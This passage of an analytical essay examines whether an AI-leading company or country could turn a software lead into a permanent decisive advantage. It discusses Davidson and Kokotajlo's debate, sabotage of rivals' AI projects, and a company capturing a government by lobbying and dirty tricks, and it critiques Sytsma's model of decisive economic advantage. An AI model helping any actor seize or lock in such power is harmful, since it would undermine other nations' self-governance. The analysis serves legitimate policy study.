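However, Binder deliberately assumes production methods from 2017 and AI no better than people, while Kokotajlo's leader has superintelligence. Kokotajlo puts the chance between 5% and 50% that such AI could design microscopic self-replicating machines and get them built in under three months, using existing laboratories around the world. Davidson agrees that the chance is above 5%, but he is unsure whether physical capital would double in less than three months so soon after the software explosion. He thinks such fast doubling is more likely if the explosion comes later, because robotics will have had longer to improve.

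Davidson has moved some way towards Kokotajlo's view. He originally counted the lead from when a company first built AI that could do all human work. He now thinks it should be counted from the end of the software explosion, when the AI is far more capable. In the scenario he finds most plausible, a company has a six-month lead, $250 billion of physical capital, and robots that double every month at first and then faster. The acceleration is essential because six monthly doublings would bring the company's capital to only $16 trillion. He still thinks the company would probably fail to make its lead permanent, but he is less confident than before.

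The table may also make the task look harder than it is. Homes and restaurants are part of the world's capital but don't help anyone build robots. If only a tenth of the $400 trillion were useful for further growth, a company with $1 trillion of useful capital and a six-month lead would have to double it every five weeks instead of every three.

They also disagree about what happens to factories outside the leading country. Davidson expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. In Germany, for example, American AI would direct workers as they used local machines to build robots, and those robots would build more robots there. German engineers could study the robots, and the German government could tax them.

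Kokotajlo agrees that this would happen but doubts it would help Germany much. He points out that European colonisers built mines, railways and factories in Africa, America and India without making the local people their equals. He also thinks tax revenue would be of little use to Germany, because the leader wouldn't sell its best AI or machines to anyone who might use them to compete with it.

The colonial comparison is weaker than it looks, because the colonisers often ruled the places where they built. As long as Germany governs itself, it can tax or seize a foreign company's factory, and the company would need force to prevent that.

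Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagree about how much the leader would need companies such as ASML. Davidson points out that ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with a follower instead. Kokotajlo replies that the leader could buy ASML, hire its staff, pay its suppliers to work for the leader, or steal its data. Davidson doubts that theft would work, since companies like this keep important information on offline computers and in their employees' heads. He thinks copying the machines would take so many months, even with the suppliers' help, that the leader would run out of time.

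Much also depends on how many companies have the best AI. If several American companies had it, competition between them would leave German manufacturers with much of the profit, and some of the American companies would probably help the Germans copy American inventions. If only one company had it, that company could refuse to help. Davidson therefore thinks that if no single company outgrew the world, the United States as a whole would outgrow it only if the government restricted trade. Otherwise American companies would have no particular reason to share the gains with each other but not with ASML.

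The argument assumes a very large software lead. Davidson estimates that a six-month lead in Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* scenario amounts to about 6 OOMs. With the median values used earlier, the gap never went above 3 OOMs. With a smaller gap, the leader's AI would have less of an advantage in designing factories, and followers could copy those factories more easily.

Kokotajlo also accepts that economic growth wouldn't be enough. He says his imaginary Israel would eventually have to conquer territory or go into space, because otherwise the rest of the world would catch up.

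### Using force

The leader might need a smaller economic advantage if it could win a war. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) compares countries' military strength using Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have been at least 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier.

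Most of his examples are weapons. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived, and a modern fighter plane could shoot down planes from 30 years earlier until it ran out of ammunition. No country took over the world, he argues, because there were always several at about the same level.

He uses these comparisons to argue that a much shorter lead would be enough if AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast. In his scenario, the leading companies stop publishing and attract enormous funding, and the leader's advantage shrinks from a year to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, though on his own assumption about speed they would equal 5 to 50. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more, but he made that estimate before finding the mistake in his argument about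 how long a lead would last.

His examples compare weapons that countries had already built. A leader in software might design much better weapons and still need months or years to make them. Binder calculates that even a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year gives only four times the production. A six-month lead can be worth 50 years only if factories speed up as much as research does. Cyberattacks are the main exception, because they don't need new factories.

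In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill suggest that a country with an economy twice the size of its rival's could be 30 years ahead in technology, enough for military dominance. Economies have recently taken about 30 years to double. But the American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, or three doublings, and the United States isn't 90 years ahead of Britain in technology. A larger economy could give a country that kind of technological lead only if technology stopped spreading between countries.

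A comment on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggests an upper limit on the resources an AI would need to make its lead permanent. An AI that controlled resources worth more than half of world output could probably conquer the rest of the world by ordinary military means, without unproven technology.

Even that may not be enough against nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either, because both could retaliate. When a critic raised this objection, Davidson accepted that he should have dealt with it. A country with a large enough technological lead might be able to stop its rivals from retaliating, or move most of its industry into space, where they couldn't reach it. Moving industry into space would probably take far longer than a six-month lead would allow.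 Stopping retaliation might be quicker, but the leader would have to be very confident that it would work the first time.

If the leader disarmed its rivals, it could keep its position even after their software caught up, for as long as it could stop them from rearming. In Bostrom's example, the leader would have six months to design, build and use whatever it needed.

A company might also gain power without fighting a war. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. In the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo replies that small groups often gain control of large ones. A company with advanced AI might take over the American government through better lobbying and activism, perhaps with some dirty tricks. It wouldn't have to build any factories first, but it would need an advantage in persuasion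 and political strategy, and nobody knows how large. If it succeeded, followers with equally good software would still face a government on the leader's side.

The followers could also unite against the leader. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that countries would find it harder to share AI research than to organise a trade embargo, because the research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. That argument is weaker once AI does the research, because a coalition could share its best model by copying the weights.

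### Holding followers back

A leader should need a smaller advantage to delay a follower than to defeat it. If the leader is near the software ceiling, each month of delay adds about a month to its lead. But the follower resumes catching up as soon as the leader stops obstructing it. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to obstruct the follower indefinitely or use the extra time to do something permanent.

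This is why sabotage matters so much in the argument between Davidson and Kokotajlo. If the leader could use it to delay everyone else's superintelligence for years, ASML could no longer wait for a better offer, and physical capital wouldn't have to double every few weeks. Davidson thinks this may be Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

Forethought also considers legal ways for a company to protect its lead. The company could lobby for favourable regulation and make the government depend on its services, or buy most of the world's AI chips. Better software would help it outbid its rivals, because it would get more use out of each chip and might attract more investment. A government might help by combining the country's chips in one national project to beat a foreign rival, then putting the leading company in charge.

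Control of chips could last for years, because rivals would probably need that long to build their own chip industries, while a lead in software might last only months. The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, points out that once AI can do most jobs, economic power will depend largely on how much AI a country can run, much as it depends on labour today. So a leader that controlled the supply of chips would also control much of its rivals' workforce. To make its lead permanent, it would need to keep that control until it had some other lasting advantage.

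Followers can also sabotage the leader's AI projects. The idea of "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) is that countries will deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to disable any AI project that comes too close to achieving it. A follower could damage the leader's data centres even if its own AI were worse. The more openly a leader tried to make its advantage permanent, the more reason its rivals would have to act while they still could.

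Delaying a rival's software may also do little to slow its industrial growth. In their Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to build human-level AI and still win the industrial race that followed. If such a country already had more factories and could build new ones faster, the leader would have to keep it from getting good AI long enough to overcome that industrial advantage.

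## When does an economic lead keep growing instead of fading?

If being richer helps a leader grow faster than its rival, its economic lead could keep growing even after the rival's AI has become just as good, and the leader may not need to do anything dramatic to sustain it. Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), the RAND report behind the two-economy model mentioned earlier, works out when this would happen and when the lead would fade.

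He defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which a lead keeps reinforcing itself, so the follower can't realistically restore the balance in time to matter. The definition depends on whether the gap is growing, not on its size. The leader doesn't have to coerce anyone, and the advantage may not be permanent, because conditions can change.

In his Substack summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the example of DeepSeek's R1. In January 2025, R1 appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost, but that didn't by itself give China more data centres or lead more companies to use AI.

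### Three gaps that affect one another

Sytsma compares the two economies by the quality of their technology (x), how much they use AI (z) and how much hardware they have to run it (h). Each letter stands for the gap between leader and follower, as a natural logarithm. A gap of 0 means they are equal, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The gaps change over time as follows:

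dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + β × (the smaller of z and h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ × (the amount by which z exceeds h)

dh/dt = ψ + μy + λ₃h

Here y is the income gap, and time is in years. The last term in the second equation is zero unless z is larger than h. The table explains the coefficients, which are unrelated to the λ, β and μ in earlier formulas.

| Coefficient | What it controls | Range in the simulations | Basis |
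|---|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | How fast the technology gap closes (if negative) or feeds its own growth (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research goes out of date; estimates of a software explosion |
| λ₂ | How fast the follower catches up in using AI | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| λ₃ | How fast the follower catches up on hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time to build chip factories and data centres |
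| β | How much using AI improves technology | 0 to 1 | Guess |
| ρ | How much better technology increases the use of AI | 0 to 1 | Guess |
| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | AI infrastructure spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back the use of AI | 0.1 to 0.9 | Guess |
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, use and hardware | 0 to 1 | Guess |

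### When the gap fades and when it grows

In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investors quickly supply whatever capital the more productive economy can use. The income gap y is then x + z. Once the head start is over, the gap fades if both of these conditions hold:

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0

λ₁λ₂ > βρ

In other words, the lead fades only if the follower catches up faster than technology and the use of AI boost each other. Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so that each gap would halve in about three and a half years by itself. The leader starts with twice the follower's income, with half of the log income gap due to better technology and half to using more AI. The table shows what happens when β and ρ are both 0.1 and when both are 0.3.

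| β and ρ | λ₁λ₂ | βρ | Income ratio at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 2 | 6.6 | About 170 |

In both rows, the follower has the same ability to copy technology and adopt AI. In the second row, the leader learns so much from using AI that its technology improves faster than the follower can catch up, and the better technology leads it to use even more AI. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel, and it doesn't require AI to do AI research.

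If better technology directly helps the leader improve its technology further, as in an intelligence explosion, λ₁ is positive. Because λ₂ is negative, λ₁λ₂ is then also negative and can't be larger than βρ, so the gap always grows in this model.

### Scarce hardware and slow investment

Sytsma considers four cases, depending on whether hardware is plentiful or scarce and whether capital adjusts quickly or slowly.

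With plentiful hardware and fast capital, only the two conditions above matter. If hardware is scarce, the leader can't run all the AI it would like to, which weakens the flywheel. But a richer leader can buy more hardware, run more AI, learn from it and become richer still. With fast capital, this reinvestment loop makes the gap grow if

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

For example, if λ₁ and λ₃ are both −0.2 and β is 0.5, μ has to be above about 0.057, which Sytsma converts to spending about 6% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. He puts cloud infrastructure spending in late 2025 at a few tenths of a percent of world output, and regards 10% as comparable to a wartime mobilisation.

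When capital adjusts slowly, the leader's extra productivity takes longer to raise its income. Capital has a weight of 0.3 in the model, so a leader whose technology and use of AI make it twice as productive as the follower would at first have only about 1.6 times the follower's income, approaching twice as it built more factories and machines. If hardware is plentiful, this delay doesn't affect whether the gap eventually grows or fades.

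When hardware is scarce and capital is slow, both delays operate at once, and Sytsma finds no simple rule for what happens. But if the inequality for the reinvestment loop holds, the gap still grows, even with slow capital. One race can also pass through several of these cases, for example if the leader uses so much AI that it runs short of hardware.

### What happened in 4,000 simulated races

Nobody knows most of these coefficients, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the first table. Every value within a range was equally likely, and he drew each coefficient independently of the others. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital was either fast or slow. He ran each of the eight combinations 500 times.

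Sytsma counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A leader that starts with the same income as the follower has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio. He doesn't think 100 is special, and a threshold of 50 gives nearly the same results.

In 2,024 runs, or about half, the leader reached the hundredfold gap. In another 28%, the gap was set to keep growing, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. In the remaining 21%, the gap was set to fade.

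A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more likely. With fast capital, the gap reached that size in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% of runs with a two-year one. With slow capital, the share rose from 39% to 58%. But the length of the head start had little effect on whether the gap would eventually close. The share of runs in which the gap was set to fade stayed between 20% and 24%.

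Nearly all the hundredfold gaps involved self-reinforcing technology:

| Main driver | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing technology (positive λ₁) | 1,942 | 96% |
| Reinvestment in hardware | 80 | 4% |
| Development flywheel alone | 2 | 0.1% |

The flywheel alone rarely kept a lead growing, because leaders that used much more AI usually ran short of hardware. After that, their lead depended on reinvestment. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it. Some leaders with the technology took only three years.

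### Does this mean a decisive advantage is likely?

In his Substack summary, Sytsma concludes from these results that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions". That is hard to accept, because the results depend so much on the range he chose for λ₁. Five eighths of that range is positive, so in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs he assumed that the technology gap would feed its own growth for 20 years. About 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5% of the other 1,500 or so.

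The upper end of the range is also questionable. Sytsma starts from Forethought's estimates of how much automated research would speed up software progress. Software has recently doubled about every six months, a log growth rate of 1.4 a year. If only the leader automates its research and its progress becomes four times as fast, its growth rate rises by 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this increase carries over to the general quality of the leader's technology, and that the follower fails to copy a quarter of that half. The result is 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5.

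But 0.53 is the speed at which the leader would pull ahead, whereas the model gets that speed by multiplying λ₁ by the existing gap. At a constant speed of 0.5 a year, the leader's technology would be about 150 times as good as the follower's after 10 years. With a λ₁ of 0.5, even a leader that started 10% ahead would be more than a million times as good by then. After 20 years, that ratio would have over 900 digits.

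The simulations are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for estimating how likely a decisive advantage is. Sytsma says they aren't forecasts.

### Could the follower stop the leader in time?

Sytsma reran the hundredfold cases to see whether the follower could have prevented them. In the main test, the follower acted once the leader was five times as rich and kept the same policy until year 20.

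He tried two policies. *Full-stack denial* restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to build more hardware. *Ecosystem containment* makes it harder for the leader to sell its AI in other countries, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The strong version of each policy changes the coefficients three times as much as the weak version. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap.

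| Policy | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without it.

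The policies did badly against self-reinforcing technology partly because Sytsma assumed they would have little effect on it. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by only 0.06, so a λ₁ of 0.3 falls to 0.24 and the gap keeps growing. Acting earlier helped the follower, but strong denial still prevented only about a quarter of these cases.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but this seems less reliable when the leader relies on reinvestment. Even at a fivefold gap, going from weak to strong denial raised the success rate from 30% to 93%, while starting strong denial somewhat earlier made little difference. But the follower can't be sure in advance which process is at work, and if technology is reinforcing itself, waiting to find out could hurt the follower's chances.

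### What a software ceiling would change

Sytsma holds the coefficients constant for 20 years, so technology that reinforces itself at the start keeps doing so throughout. But Cunningham and colleagues note that such feedback can weaken. It would weaken near a software ceiling.

Sytsma doesn't model a ceiling, so this is a rough extension of his equations. Near the ceiling, the leader has little left to find while the follower can still improve, so λ₁ for AI software would go from positive to negative, a much bigger change than even strong denial makes.

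This might happen before the leader becomes a hundred times as rich. In the earlier example with median values and 11 OOMs of headroom, the leader's software progress was back to about 1 OOM a year by month 19. The fastest leaders in Sytsma's simulations took about three years to reach a hundredfold income gap, and half of the leaders with self-reinforcing technology took 10 years or more.

However, a ceiling on AI software wouldn't stop the leader from using more AI or buying more hardware. Suppose that when the leader reaches the ceiling, it is ten times as rich as the follower, with half the gap (in logs) coming from technology and half from using more AI. Suppose also that hardware is plentiful and capital adjusts quickly. From then on, λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, except in the last row.

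| After the leader reaches the ceiling | Income ratio at the ceiling | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak loops (β and ρ are both 0.1) | 10 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Strong loops (β and ρ are both 0.25) | 10 | 19 | 45 | About 520 |
| ρ is 0.25, but using AI no longer improves technology (β is 0) | 10 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Strong loops, but the follower copies technology much faster | 10 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

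An economic lead can outlast a software lead, but only if the remaining feedback loops are strong enough to sustain it without any further software explosion. Otherwise, in this model, even a tenfold lead eventually fades, though larger leads take longer to do so.

The third row shows why it matters what the leader learns from using AI. If it learns only how to make better AI software, that learning also ends at the ceiling, and neither the flywheel nor the reinvestment loop can then keep the gap growing within Sytsma's ranges. But his technology variable covers production methods in general. A leader with the best possible AI software could still learn to build better robots, run factories more efficiently or design better chips. Those improvements would have limits too, but the leader might reach them much later.

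The last row uses the copying rate from *Agreements Have a Clock*, at which the gap halves about every six and a half months. At the fastest rate Sytsma considers, halving it takes about 2.3 years. The six-and-a-half-month figure is for AI capability, and the follower would probably need longer to copy a whole economy's production methods. But if it could copy them nearly as fast, the leader's advantage would fade despite the strong loops.

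Scarce hardware would also make it harder for the leader to stay ahead. The lead grows in the second row because the leader can run as much AI as it wants. If hardware became the constraint, and the follower's hardware also caught up at a rate of 0.2 a year, μ would have to be above about 0.09 for the lead to keep growing. By Sytsma's conversion, that is about 9% of GDP a year, close to the top of his range.

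Sytsma includes an illustrative "scaling wall" case in which the follower soon returns to near parity. But he assumes both very weak loops and fast-spreading technology in that case, so we can't infer from it what would happen if a leader hit a software ceiling with strong loops already running.

The simulations without self-reinforcing technology are a better guide. Only about 5% of them reached a hundredfold gap, which suggests that the loops would rarely produce such a large lead by themselves. But the simulated leaders began with only a modest head start. Leaders that had just been through a software explosion might begin much further ahead, so more of them would probably reach that gap.

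A country that trails in software could catch up when software reaches its ceiling and then become the economic leader. Once the gap has closed, the flywheel and the reinvestment loop help whichever country uses more AI or has more hardware. Sytsma says China's ability to build infrastructure and adopt AI on a large scale could give it an advantage even without the best models.

### What the model leaves out

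Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour in any task. In an appendix, he makes AI a less perfect substitute and finds that a decisive advantage remains possible, although it may come earlier or later.

Suppose AI does nine times as much work as people. A 10% increase in AI then adds about 9% to total effective labour with perfect substitution, and about 7.5% with an elasticity of substitution of 2. But if AI does a tenth as much work as people, the same increase adds about 0.9% with perfect substitution and 2.4% with an elasticity of 2.

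The appendix doesn't work through elasticities below 1, where a shortage of human workers would limit output. If people remained essential in construction or government, for example, the leader's advantage in using AI might stop raising its income long before it was a hundred times as rich.

The follower's ability to catch up may also depend on how far behind it is. Sytsma notes that an economy that is far behind has more to copy. If this made the follower catch up faster as the gap widened, a lead that would otherwise grow forever could settle at a fixed size, though possibly a very large one.

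The model has only two economies and leaves out alliances and trade in goods and services. It also compares income per person, regardless of the size of each economy, so a small country could satisfy Sytsma's conditions for a decisive economic advantage and still have a much smaller economy than its rival. In Davidson's argument about outgrowing the world, by contrast, a leader needs more than half of world output in order to grow faster than the rest of the world combined.

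Finally, Sytsma assumes that AI does what its owners want and that neither side uses force, though a follower that expected to fall permanently behind might well sabotage the leader.
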